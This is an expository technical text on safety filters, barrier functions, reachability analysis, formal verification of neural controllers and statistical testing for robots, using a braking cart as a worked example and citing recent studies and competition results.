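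A cart at 9 m moving at 4 m/s is 1 m from the wall, so $V_0 = 1$. After one step of full braking it would be at 9.39 m, so $V_1 = 0.61$, and after two at 9.76 m, so $V_2 = 0.24$. The value falls until it settles at −3, because the cart would need 3 m more track to stop. The states whose final value is at least zero form the largest safe set. For a cart moving towards the wall, the final value is $10 - p - v^2/4$, the same function as $h$.

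If gusts or model errors can also affect the physical system, the program takes the minimum over all disturbances in a stated range, so the result holds even for the worst disturbance in that range.

A filter based on $V$ usually lets every command through while $V$ is positive. When $V$ reaches zero, the filter applies the command that maximises $V$, which for the cart is full braking. At 5 m and 3 m/s, this filter would let the cart accelerate at 2 m/s², whereas the CBF filter with $\alpha = 1$ requires gentle braking.

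As in dynamic programming, the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, computed $V$ for a simulated car-like robot with three state variables, on a grid of about 5.1 million points. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, put the method's limit at six continuous state variables. A drone with twelve is far beyond that limit unless engineers can split its motion into smaller parts.

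### Filters that keep a backup plan

A predictive safety filter never computes the whole safe set. At each step, the program solves an MPC problem with a terminal set, but its objective is to change the policy's proposed command as little as possible:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad g(x_i,u_i) \le 0, \quad x_T \in S_f.$$

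The terminal set $S_f$ can be small. For the cart, it could be all states in which the cart stands still in front of the wall. The machine carries out $u_0$ and keeps the rest of the sequence as a backup plan. If the program finds no better plan at the next step, the machine can follow the backup plan into $S_f$. As long as the model is correct, one safe plan at the start guarantees a safe plan at every later step.

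The horizon limits which states the filter can approve. With $T = 10$ steps, or 1 s, the filter can't approve any state in which the cart moves faster than 2 m/s, because the cart could not stop in time. Stopping from 4 m/s takes 20 steps. A longer horizon makes the filter less restrictive but the optimisation slower. For a nonlinear plant, the optimisation problem is nonconvex, so a solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

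Model predictive shielding saves most of this effort by choosing a standard backup manoeuvre in advance, such as full braking. The program simulates one step of the proposed command followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated system ends up safe, the machine carries out the command; otherwise, it starts the backup manoeuvre immediately.

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses a similar shield for robots that work near people. Before each short step, the shield computes everywhere the robot could be during that step and an emergency stop after it, allowing for measurement errors, disturbances and delays. It also computes everywhere a person could reach in that time. If the two regions never overlap at the same moment, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed the check. If an arm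 needs 0.3 s to stop and a hand can move at 2 m/s, the shield has to keep them at least 0.6 m apart, plus the distance the arm travels.

### Shields built from temporal logic

Computer scientists also build shields from a finite model of the controlled system. The engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Examples are "the cart never reaches the wall" and "after a stop request, the cart stays still until someone resets it". The second rule depends on the order of events, which a single safe set of positions and speeds can't express.

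A synthesis program then proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the plant's states into a finite number of cells. If a rule refers to earlier events, such as a stop request, it adds a memory of them to the state.
2. It records which cells each command could lead to.
3. It deletes every cell that breaks the rule.
4. It deletes every cell from which each available command might lead to a deleted cell, and repeats this until nothing changes.

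In the remaining cells, the shield blocks any command that might lead to a deleted cell. The result is exact if the system itself has finitely many states, as a valve with three positions does.

Dividing a continuous plant's states into cells introduces an error. Suppose the cart's cells are 0.5 m long and 0.2 m/s wide. In one 0.1 s braking step from 4 m/s, the cart moves 0.39 m. This may take it into the next cell, so the finite model has to allow for a full cell of movement in each step. Stopping takes 20 steps, so the model allows 10 m for a stop that takes 4 m, and the shield rejects many safe states. Shortening the cells to 1 cm removes nearly all of this error but requires 50 times as many cells.

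### What each method must know and compute

Schoellig and colleagues compare the first three methods mainly by how they represent the safe set and when they do the work.

| Method | What it requires | Work in advance | Work at each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HJ reachability | Equations of motion, limits, range of disturbances | A value for every grid point; grows exponentially with the number of state variables | Look up one value |
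| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid $h$ | Finding $h$, which is difficult for nonlinear plants | Solve one small optimisation problem |
| Predictive filter | A model, limits, a small terminal set and its controller | Computing the terminal set | Plan a whole trajectory |
| Temporal-logic shield | A finite model that includes every possible transition | Deleting unsafe cells | Look up the permitted commands |

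HJ reachability finds the largest safe set, to within the accuracy of the grid, while a CBF generally describes a smaller one. Wang and colleagues recommend the numerical HJ method or a hand-built CBF for systems with few state variables and known equations, and learned approximations for systems with many state variables.

### Training with the filter switched on

If engineers add a filter only after training, the policy has learned to control a system in which its commands always take effect, which is no longer the case. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested using a predictive filter during PPO training for a Crazyflie drone. They passed every command through the filter, reduced the reward by $\alpha$ times the squared size of each correction, and started every run in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

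In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits, so following the path exactly would violate them. The maximum return was 250. The table compares this method with standard training, in which the only safeguard, if any, was a penalty for each violation.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
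| Standard, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Standard, best penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| With filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| With filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Final return was 2% higher than with the best standard training, a small gain next to a standard deviation of about 14 points. The benefits were clearer during training, when violations almost disappeared and the policy reached 80% of its final return in far fewer steps. Each step took about five times as long because the program had to solve an optimisation problem, but with a slower, more realistic simulator the extra time was only about 14%.

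With $\alpha = 1$, the policy came to depend on the filter, and its return collapsed when the filter was removed. With $\alpha = 10$, the average return did not collapse without the filter, but every policy tested still broke the limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that engineers should leave the filter on.

On the real Crazyflie, the best filtered policy scored 316, compared with 312 for standard training with a penalty and 264 without one. Each policy flew only five times.

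### Dropping the filter after training

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) come to the opposite conclusion for humanoids in *CBF-RL*. They use a CBF filter only in simulation and try to train the policy so that it no longer needs one, because a humanoid has little computing power to spare and noisy estimates of its own position make an explicit filter hard to run.

They simplify the robot to a point $q$ that moves at whatever velocity $w$ the policy chooses. The CBF condition is then $\nabla h^\top w \ge -\alpha h$, and the smallest correction has a closed formula:

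$$w_{\text{safe}} = w + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h^\top w}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\,\nabla h \quad \text{whenever} \quad \nabla h^\top w < -\alpha h.$$

If the robot is 1 m from an obstacle, heads straight for it at 1.5 m/s and $\alpha = 1$, the formula reduces the speed to 1 m/s without changing any sideways movement. Because the program needs no solver, it can filter the velocities of thousands of simulated robots at once. The reward also falls when the policy proposes an unsafe velocity.

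Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately on a simple task in which a point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They measured each success rate over 1,000 random layouts.

| Trained with | Filter in use | No filter in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

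Without a filter in use, any advantage of the policy trained with both parts over the one trained on the reward alone could be due to chance. Its lead was clearer, 91.7% to 87.6%, when the training and tests included random errors in the motion. The table also shows that removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to more than 7%.

The hardware tests used a Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when an operator's speed command would have sent it into them. It also climbed stairs with 30 cm risers, where a policy trained without the CBF caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues describe individual runs and give no success rates for the robot. The policy may have learned the filter's behaviour, but nothing enforces that behaviour once the filter is removed, so it is a soft constraint like those in constrained training.

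### Whether a filter costs performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not limit what a policy can achieve, although many researchers have assumed that it does. Their theorem concerns an ideal filter, which changes a command only if that command would take the physical system out of the largest safe set.

The proof relies on the fact that such a filter makes every policy safe and leaves policies that are already safe unchanged. The set of filtered policies therefore produces the same behaviours as the set of safe policies, so the best return is the same for both. An algorithm that would find the best policy on an ordinary plant will also find the best policy on the filtered one.

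The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe set, the plant and the filter don't change over time, rewards are bounded, and the learning algorithm converges. It also assumes that engineers keep using the same filter after training. The theorem covers final performance but not how long training will take.

A filter with a smaller safe set can reduce performance. Suppose the cart must travel from rest at 0 m to rest at the wall as fast as possible. With the largest safe set, it accelerates for 5 m, brakes for 5 m and arrives after 4.47 s. With the cautious set for worn brakes, $p + v^2/3 \le 10$, it must start braking at 4.29 m and takes 4.83 s. The theorem also doesn't cover the CBF filter with $\alpha = 1$, because that filter lowers some commands that would have been safe.

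Oh and colleagues tested such filters on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. One filter simulated each proposed command followed by a learned fallback policy, and let the command through only if the car could still stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. Policies trained with the filter earned as much reward as those trained with plain soft actor-critic on one task, and more on the other. The check was exact because the filter used the same simulator as the task. On a real machine, errors in the filter's model would make the check less accurate.

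### Errors in the model and the measurements

Like HJ reachability, CBFs and predictive filters can allow for a stated range of disturbances and model errors. A robust CBF includes the uncertainty in its condition, and a predictive filter tightens its limits, as robust MPC does. The guarantee then applies only if the actual disturbances and errors stay within the stated range.

Choosing that range is hard in practice. For the real Crazyflie, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared measured states with their model's predictions. The largest error was 0.127, but they set the filter's bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations, because the data contained many outliers. The assumption behind the guarantee was therefore false for some recorded steps. A bound of 0.127 would have covered them all but would have made the filter more cautious.

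Errors in the estimated state have a similar effect. If the cart's position estimate can be off by 0.2 m and its speed estimate by 0.1 m/s, the filter must check $(p + 0.2) + (v + 0.1)^2/4 \le 10$. At a measured 4 m/s, it must start full braking at 5.6 m instead of 6 m. If a robot's estimate drifts by an unknown amount, no fixed margin can guarantee safety.

A filter can also use a model and uncertainty estimates learned from data. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) start from a learned model with calibrated error bounds, as safe exploration methods do. They train a backup policy against the worst-case dynamics within those bounds. At each step, the filter considers the commands from which the backup policy could still recover under any dynamics within the bounds, and picks the one closest to what the original policy proposed.

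The guarantee is a probability of staying safe over a finite number of steps. Curi and colleagues point out that no filter can guarantee more than this when the noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a gust too strong for any command to counter, a machine that acts 50 times a second will meet one every 200 seconds on average.

### Sampling and chattering

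A filter that checks only the present state can act too late. Suppose the cart is at 5.9 m, moving at 4 m/s, and could stop with 0.1 m to spare. The filter classifies the state as safe and lets the policy accelerate at 2 m/s². At the next check, 0.1 s later, the cart is at 6.31 m and moving at 4.2 m/s. It now needs 4.41 m to stop but has only 3.69 m.

Engineers often add a hand-tuned margin to cover the time between checks. Borquez instead computes the margin with a second HJ calculation, which assumes that both the command and the disturbance push the plant towards danger for one sampling interval. The filter switches on as soon as the plant could leave the safe set before the next check. For the cart at 4 m/s, this moves the start of braking from 6 m to 5.18 m. In a simulation with a 0.2 s interval, the robot hit an obstacle under the usual rule but avoided it under the new one. The simulations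 assumed an exact model and perfect state estimates.

The continuous CBF condition has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues prove that, for their simplified robot, holding each command constant for a short interval can push $h$ below zero only by an amount that approaches zero as the interval shrinks. They trained with intervals of 5 milliseconds. Engineers can also use a discrete version of the condition, which limits how far $h$ may fall by the next sample.

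Chattering happens when a policy keeps issuing commands that would take the system across the boundary of the safe set. The filter brakes, the cart returns just inside the set, the policy accelerates again and the cycle repeats. The commands can then swing between +2 and −2 m/s² many times a second, which wears motors and gears. CBF filters usually avoid this because they correct gradually. Looking several steps ahead and training with the filter also help. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulations, penalising corrections reduced the rate at which the commands changed by more than half at $\alpha = 1$ and by over three quarters at $\alpha = 10$.

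But the penalty is hard to tune. In one of Thumm and colleagues' tasks, subtracting 0.01 for each intervention made no difference, while subtracting 0.1 taught the policy to avoid interventions above all else, and its performance collapsed. Their method instead checks each of the policy's longer actions in advance. If an action might trigger an emergency stop, the method replaces it with a random action that passes the check, or moves its target to a nearby point that the robot can reach safely. They report no safety violations and few emergency stops, and they also demonstrated the method on a real six-joint arm near a person.

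### When no command satisfies every limit

Two safety limits can conflict even when each is reasonable on its own. At 5 m and 3 m/s, the cart's filter requires a command of at most −0.17 m/s². If a second vehicle follows so closely that the cart must accelerate at 0.5 m/s² or more to avoid being hit, no command satisfies both limits, and the optimisation has no solution. The overlap of two safe sets is therefore not necessarily a safe set. An HJ calculation that includes both limits from the start would exclude such a state, but it would need extra state variables for the second vehicle.

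In practice, the usual remedy is to soften the constraints by penalizing violations. According to Schoellig and colleagues, if the problem is convex and the linear penalty is large enough, the program exceeds a limit only when it cannot satisfy all of them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues needed softened constraints to fly the real drone, and they attribute the 0.22% of violations in training to the softening. A softened filter always returns a command, but the engineer has to decide in advance which limit the filter should violate if it has to.

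### Robots with no known safe set

Engineers know at least one safe state to return to for the cart, a drone over an empty floor, or an arm that can freeze in place. But a walking humanoid that freezes mid-stride falls over. It also has dozens of state variables and makes repeated contact with the ground, so neither a grid nor a hand-built CBF is practical for the whole body.

A filter can use a simplified model of the robot. Yang and colleagues modeled the G1 robot as a moving point when it avoided obstacles, and modeled only its swinging foot when it was on stairs. With the point model, the filter can keep the point away from an obstacle, but it doesn't check whether the robot can slow down as quickly as required without falling.

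Another approach is to learn the safe set by trial and error in a simulator. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) trains a second critic, $Q_{\text{safe}}$, with a reward that does not depend on the task. The reward is up to 1 point per step for keeping away from danger, with a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. The penalty grows over the course of a run to offset discounting, which would otherwise shrink the penalty for a late crash. A perfectly trained critic assigns positive values to states from which the plant can stay safe and negative values to states from which a crash is inevitable. The filter lets a command through if its $Q_{\text{safe}}$ exceeds a threshold, and otherwise applies the command with the highest $Q_{\text{safe}}$.

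With the exact values, a threshold of zero would guarantee safety. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates these values, so the guarantee is lost. They raise the threshold until the filter works in tests, which makes it more cautious. They tried it on a simulated car, a real soft robotic limb and a simulated plant with the same equations as the cart.

Besides the filter that simulated a safe stop, Oh and colleagues tested one that relied on a learned value alone. It reduced violations compared with CPO and plain soft actor-critic but did not eliminate them. They could add the simulated check because the car had a safe stop available. A running humanoid has no equally simple manoeuvre, so its filter has to rely on the learned value in the states where an error would make it fall.

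## Proving properties of a neural controller

Before deploying a finished policy, engineers can also try to prove that it behaves correctly without a filter. The proof shows that the closed loop formed by the network and a model of the plant converges to its target, or stays out of an unsafe set, from every starting state in a given region. Tests can't show this because they cover only finitely many of the region's infinitely many starting states.

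One approach is to find a certificate, a function whose change over a single step is enough to prove the property. The other is reachability analysis, which computes, step by step, a set containing every state the plant could reach.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Let $g(x)$ be the state one step after $x$ when the policy chooses the command, and let $x^\star$ be the target. A Lyapunov function $V$ proves convergence if

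$$V(x^\star) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq x^\star, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 and for every state in a set that the plant cannot leave. Take the plant $x^+ = 1.1x + u$ with a controller that returns $u = -x$. The next state is $0.1x$, so $V = x^2$ falls by 99% at every step.

The usual choice for the set is a level set, all states with $V(x) < \rho$ inside a box $B$. As long as $V$ keeps decreasing, a plant that starts there can't reach $V = \rho$, but it could still leave through a side of the box. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, therefore check that for every state in $B$, either $V(x) \ge \rho$, or $V$ decreases as required and the next state is still in $B$. They warn that requiring the decrease across the whole box, though simpler, is likely to fail even when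 a valid certificate exists.

A barrier certificate proves that the plant stays in a safe set, but not that it reaches a particular state. It uses the same condition as a barrier filter, $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$ wherever $h \ge 0$, but the policy's own commands must satisfy it at every state in the set, without a filter correcting them.

The cart's well-behaved controller, $u = (9 - p) - 2v$, fails this check with the barrier function $h = 10 - p - v^2/4$. At 9.96 m and 0.4 m/s, only full braking at 2 m/s² can stop the cart before the wall. The controller brakes at only 1.76 m/s², so the cart hits the wall. A run from rest at 0 m would not reveal this, because the cart never passes 9 m. The controller is safe when the cart starts there, but not when it starts at some other states in the safe set, so any safety claim must specify the starting states it covers.

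### Finding a certificate from counterexamples

Nobody can guess a Lyapunov function for most neural controllers, so engineers often train a second network to represent $V$. Counterexample-guided training repeats the following steps:

1. A training program adjusts $V$, and often the policy too, until the conditions hold at a sample of states.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails.
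3. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the sample and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid.

In the cart example, counterexamples lead to a better candidate. Let $e = p - 9$ be the cart's distance past the target, and suppose that the same controller acts continuously. The first candidate is $V = e^2$. A cart 0.1 m past the target and still moving away is a counterexample, because $e^2$ is growing. Adding speed gives $V = e^2 + v^2$, which changes at a rate of $-4v^2$. That rate is zero for a cart at rest 0.5 m from the target, so $V$ doesn't fall. A third candidate, $V = 3e^2 + 2ev + v^2$, changes at a rate of $-2(e^2 + v^2)$, which is negative everywhere except at rest at the target.

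This calculation holds only while the command stays within the motor's limits of ±2 m/s². The largest level set that meets this condition is $V \le 8/9$, and inside it the cart never goes beyond 9.67 m. For a cart starting at rest, the set extends only 0.54 m from the target. The controller actually brings the cart in from 9 m away, so a policy can work in a region where it hasn't been certified.

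The training loop may never finish, because a change in the weights that removes one counterexample can create another. Proofs are also difficult near the target, where $V$ and its rate of change both approach zero. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues leave out a small level set around the target and prove that every run from the larger region enters that set in finite time. This is slightly weaker than proving convergence to the target.

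### Bounding what a network can do

The verifier must show that a function $F$, such as the decrease in $V$, is positive at every state in a box. It can't evaluate $F$ at every state, so it computes a lower bound on $F$ that holds across the whole box. If that bound is above zero, the proof is complete.

The simplest way to get a bound is to pass ranges through the calculation. For $x^+ = 1.1x + u$ with $u = -x$ and $x$ in $[1, 2]$, the term $1.1x$ lies in $[1.1, 2.2]$ and $u$ lies in $[-2, -1]$. Adding the ranges gives $[-0.9, 1.2]$. But $x^+$ simplifies to $0.1x$, so its true range is $[0.1, 0.2]$. Adding the ranges treats the two terms as independent, so the result includes impossible combinations such as $x = 1$ in the plant and $x = 2$ in the controller.

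Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping each quantity as a linear function of the original input. The verifier then subtracts $x$ from $1.1x$, gets $0.1x$, and finds the exact range. Neural networks also contain nonlinear units, which the verifier encloses between two straight lines. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs $\max(0, y)$. If $y$ can be anywhere from $\ell < 0$ to $m > 0$, then

$$a\,y \;\le\; \max(0,y) \;\le\; \frac{m}{m-\ell}\,(y - \ell)$$

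for any $a$ between 0 and 1. For $y$ in $[-1, 2]$, the upper line is $\tfrac{2}{3}(y+1)$, which gives 0.67 at $y = 0$, where the true output is 0. The verifier works backwards from the output to the input, replacing each unit by its lines, until it has a linear bound on $F$. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the box and bounds each part separately, a procedure called branch and bound. Splitting the ReLU's range at zero makes the unit exactly linear on each side. Splitting improves even the crude interval method. Dividing $[1, 2]$ into ten equal parts narrows the estimate for $x^+$ from $[-0.9, 1.2]$ to $[0, 0.3]$. But the number of parts in such a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Verifiers therefore split only the boxes that remain unsettled,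 and the rule for choosing which variable to split matters a great deal.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, first searches for a counterexample by running gradient descent from many starting points. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of bound propagation, and then branch and bound, which can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown", which is not evidence of a fault in the controller.

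### Why closed loops are harder

Checking a certificate requires bounds for only one step. Reachability analysis works without a certificate, but it has to follow the plant through many steps, each starting from the enlarged set that the previous step produced. For example, when the interval method runs for three steps from $[1, 2]$, the error grows quickly.

| Step | Interval estimate | True range |
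| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.9 to 1.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 2 | −2.19 to 2.22 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| 3 | −4.63 to 4.63 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The estimated width more than doubles at each step. After ten steps it is about 1,670, although the real plant has nearly come to rest. Keeping track of the linear relation removes the error here, but a nonlinear plant or network leaves some error at every step, and the errors compound.

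The plant's state also keeps changing between commands, so the tool has to bound the solutions of a differential equation as well as the network's outputs. Several tools do this with Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval that covers the remaining error. The tool also has to keep track of how the network's command depends on the plant's state from one step to the next. Otherwise, it makes the same mistake as the interval method.

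### What the tools have verified

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, compares tools for this problem on shared hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows seven controllers from six of those benchmarks. Each proof covers only the stated time period.

| Task | State variables | Network | Starting region | Time covered | Result |
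| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | Gap of 79 to 100 m, speeds within 0.2 m/s | 5 s | Four tools, 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Turn a rigid body without entering an unsafe set | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 0.01 wide in each variable | 3 s | Three tools, 3 to 7 s |
| Drive around an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 0.2 × 0.2, at rest | 6 s | Two tools, 135 and 412 s |
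| The same, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 0.2 × 0.2, at rest | 6 s | Four tools, 2 to 33 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | ±0.4 m and ±0.4 m/s in each direction, level | 5 s | Two tools, 33 s and 58 min |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | Not stated | 40% of the intended width | 10 s | One tool, 227 s |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 70 to 106 m away along each axis, ±0.28 m/s | 40 s | Unsolved |

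Even a small task can be hard to verify. The docking task has only four state variables, and simulated runs look stable, but the computed set of reachable states grows extremely fast. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the task's nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the target. The tool JuliaReach could verify the task in seven seconds when the range of starting speeds was halved. The pole on a cart is probably hard to verify because its controller acts every 0.02 s, so error accumulates over 500 steps in ten seconds.

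The quadrotor's network has the same layer sizes as the policy of the championship-winning MonoRace drone. But the benchmark controller acts ten times a second and the MonoRace policy acts 500 times, so five seconds of flight would take 2,500 steps with the MonoRace policy instead of 50. Even the 50-step benchmark was demanding. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN, had to split the starting region into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting region a hundredth as wide in each direction.

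The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. The benchmark's navigation task includes two networks, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on small sets of states instead of single states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Engineers who intend to verify a controller therefore have good reason to plan for verification when they train it.

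The tools can also find faults. Three of them showed within seven seconds that a 12-variable aeroplane controller breaks its limits, each by producing a run in which it does. One such run is enough to prove the violation in the model, however complicated the controller is.

Progress since 2025 has been mostly in speed. The set of verified, falsified and unknown cases hardly changed, but JuliaReach cut the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and a walking humanoid is far more complex than these benchmarks.

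A separate annual contest, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on networks alone. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Sasaki and colleagues describe its questions as open-loop, meaning that they concern a network's output for a given set of inputs, not what happens when the output changes the next input. A good result is therefore no evidence that a controlled machine is safe. Progress on these questions still helps with certificates, because the decrease in $V$ over one step is itself a single function of the state. Li and colleagues set up a check of this decrease, in one example for a system with two state variables that each range from −2 to 2.

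### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, engineers can retrain the policy, but that may introduce faults elsewhere. Blocking the last command before a crash is often too late. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the failed proof to decide which earlier commands to change.

The ReachECO method works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and give one fixed command in each. This removes the need to bound a network's output over a range of inputs. The program computes the reachable states until some of them can enter the unsafe set. It then looks for other commands that allow a safe continuation. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for a continuation one step longer. Two repairs may require different commands in the same cell, so a solver finally combines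 all the changes, and the program verifies the result.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method returns as safe is safe in the model, and that the search always ends. The search may end without finding a repair. It is certain to find an existing repair only if it tries every command, which usually takes too long, and if the repair is also safe under the method's cautious estimate of what the plant can do.

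Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers for a car approaching a slower one ahead, a task much like the cart and its wall. They repaired all five for starting gaps of up to 100 m, which took about 19 seconds per controller when full braking was the only permitted correction. The repaired controllers are safe for unlimited time in the model, because the set of reachable states eventually stopped growing. Training the controllers for another 200,000 steps with a safety objective, instead of repairing them, didn't make any of them safe in all test runs. When the repair method was given in advance the states that make a collision unavoidable, it took two seconds and changed about 8% of the policy. Supervised retraining with the same information also produced verified controllers, but changed 97% of the policy.

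Kresse and colleagues also certified three controllers for the spacecraft docking task. The certification covered a larger starting region than the competition's and continued all the way to docking, which took more than 850 steps. Each controller took between 15 and 65 minutes. One needed no changes, one needed changes in five cells, and the third, which had been safe in only 76% of test runs, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. They trained new controllers of their own type, so the competition's original network remains unverified. Still, the results suggest that choosing a controller that is easy to analyse can achieve more than waiting for a better verifier.

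In a third test, a simulated car's controller had no accidents in 1,000 runs, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. The method changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller had a rare fault or the analysis was overcautious, because the test runs almost never visited some of the changed cells. All their tasks have few state variables, and they call scaling to more variables the most important challenge ahead.

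### The model and the machine

The main objection to all these proofs is that they apply to a model of the plant, and the real machine may behave differently. Even small differences can change the result. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum task, three tools proved that the controller brings the pendulum into its goal range within half a second and keeps it there until the run ends. They assumed, as the task specifies, that the controller updates its command every 0.05 s. A fourth tool, immrax, treats every controller as acting continuously. In that model, a run from one corner of the starting region misses the goal range. Each result is correct for its own model, and the models differ only in the controller's timing.

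The quadrotor model likewise has instant thrust and torque and no air resistance. Motor lag and thrust limits made a large difference to Kunapuli and colleagues' drone policy, so a five-second proof that omits such effects gives little assurance about a real flight.

One reply is to include the differences in the proof as a bounded disturbance $w$. Li and colleagues give a condition for this:

$$V(f(x,w)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) + \psi(w),$$

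where $f(x,w)$ is the next state under the policy and $\psi(w)$ limits how much the disturbance can add to $V$. If $\psi(w)$ never exceeds $\nu$, and the condition holds throughout a level set $V \le \rho$ with $\rho \ge \nu/\kappa$, the plant can't leave that set. (As before, the proof must also show that the next state stays in the box.) Suppose the controller for $x^+ = 1.1x + u$ measures $x$ with an error of up to 0.1. It then returns $u = -(x + w)$, and the next state is $0.1x - w$. With $V = |x|$, $\kappa = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a plant that starts within 0.111 of the target stays that close, whatever the errors are.

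Another reply is to prove the property for a sound abstraction, a simpler model that includes every behaviour of a more detailed one. For example, a cart model could allow the speed to fall by anything from 0.15 to 0.2 m/s in each step of full braking. A property proved for this model also holds for good brakes, worn brakes and brakes that fade during a stop. The drawback is excess caution, since the proof has to succeed for the worst combination even if no real cart ever behaves that way.

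To prove that a car controlled using camera images stops for pedestrians, an engineer would need a mathematical description of every image that contains a pedestrian, in any clothing, posture and light, and nobody has one. A verifier can prove that the controller's command barely changes when every pixel changes by up to 1%, but a pedestrian who turns around changes many pixels by far more.

If the camera is used only to estimate a quantity such as position, engineers can replace the camera and its image-processing network in the proof with a bound on the estimation error, like the 0.1 in the example above. They can then prove that the controller tolerates any error within that bound. The bound still has to come from tests. It can fail if a knock to the camera mount or a change in lighting pushes the error outside its usual range, as the racing drones show. This approach doesn't work for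 a policy that turns pixels directly into commands, because such a policy has no intermediate estimate to bound.

Conformance tests check whether the model's bounds fit the machine. Engineers record the machine's states and commands and check that each measured next state lies in the set the model predicts. A single miss, meaning a state outside that set, refutes the model, but passing the test doesn't prove the model correct, however many steps are recorded. After 3,000 independent steps without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is still about one in 1,000 steps, or one every 20 seconds for a machine that acts 50 times a second. The recordings also need to span the whole region the proof applies to, including states near the limits, where experiments are most dangerous. If the tests find a miss, engineers have to widen the bounds and repeat the proof, which may then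 fail.

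## Testing for rare failures and hostile inputs

Most learned policies are too large or complicated to verify, so the evidence for their safety comes mainly from tests. The strength of that evidence depends on how many tests engineers run and how they choose them.

### How many trials a claim needs

The calculation behind the figures for fusion discharges gives a general rule. After $N$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

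$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The rule also applies to hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. Showing that a machine fails less than once per million hours takes about three million hours without a failure. Running day and night, one robot would need 342 years and a fleet of 1,000 would need 125 days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The count restarts whenever the policy is retrained, because the earlier hours were run with a different controller.

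When some trials fail, engineers can compute an exact binomial interval, also known as a Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 attempts. The lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate $p_L$ at which 63 or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which 63 or fewer would:

$$\sum_{i=63}^{70}\binom{70}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{70-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{63}\binom{70}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{70-i} = 0.025.$$

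NVIDIA's post about its robot benchmark RoboLab gives the interval for this case as 80.5 to 95.9%. Narrowing it to about two percentage points either side takes around 1,030 attempts. If a second policy succeeded in 56 of 70 attempts, the difference between 90% and 80% could still be due to chance. For the humanoid that completed six of ten trials on the *RPL* course, the interval is 26 to 88%.

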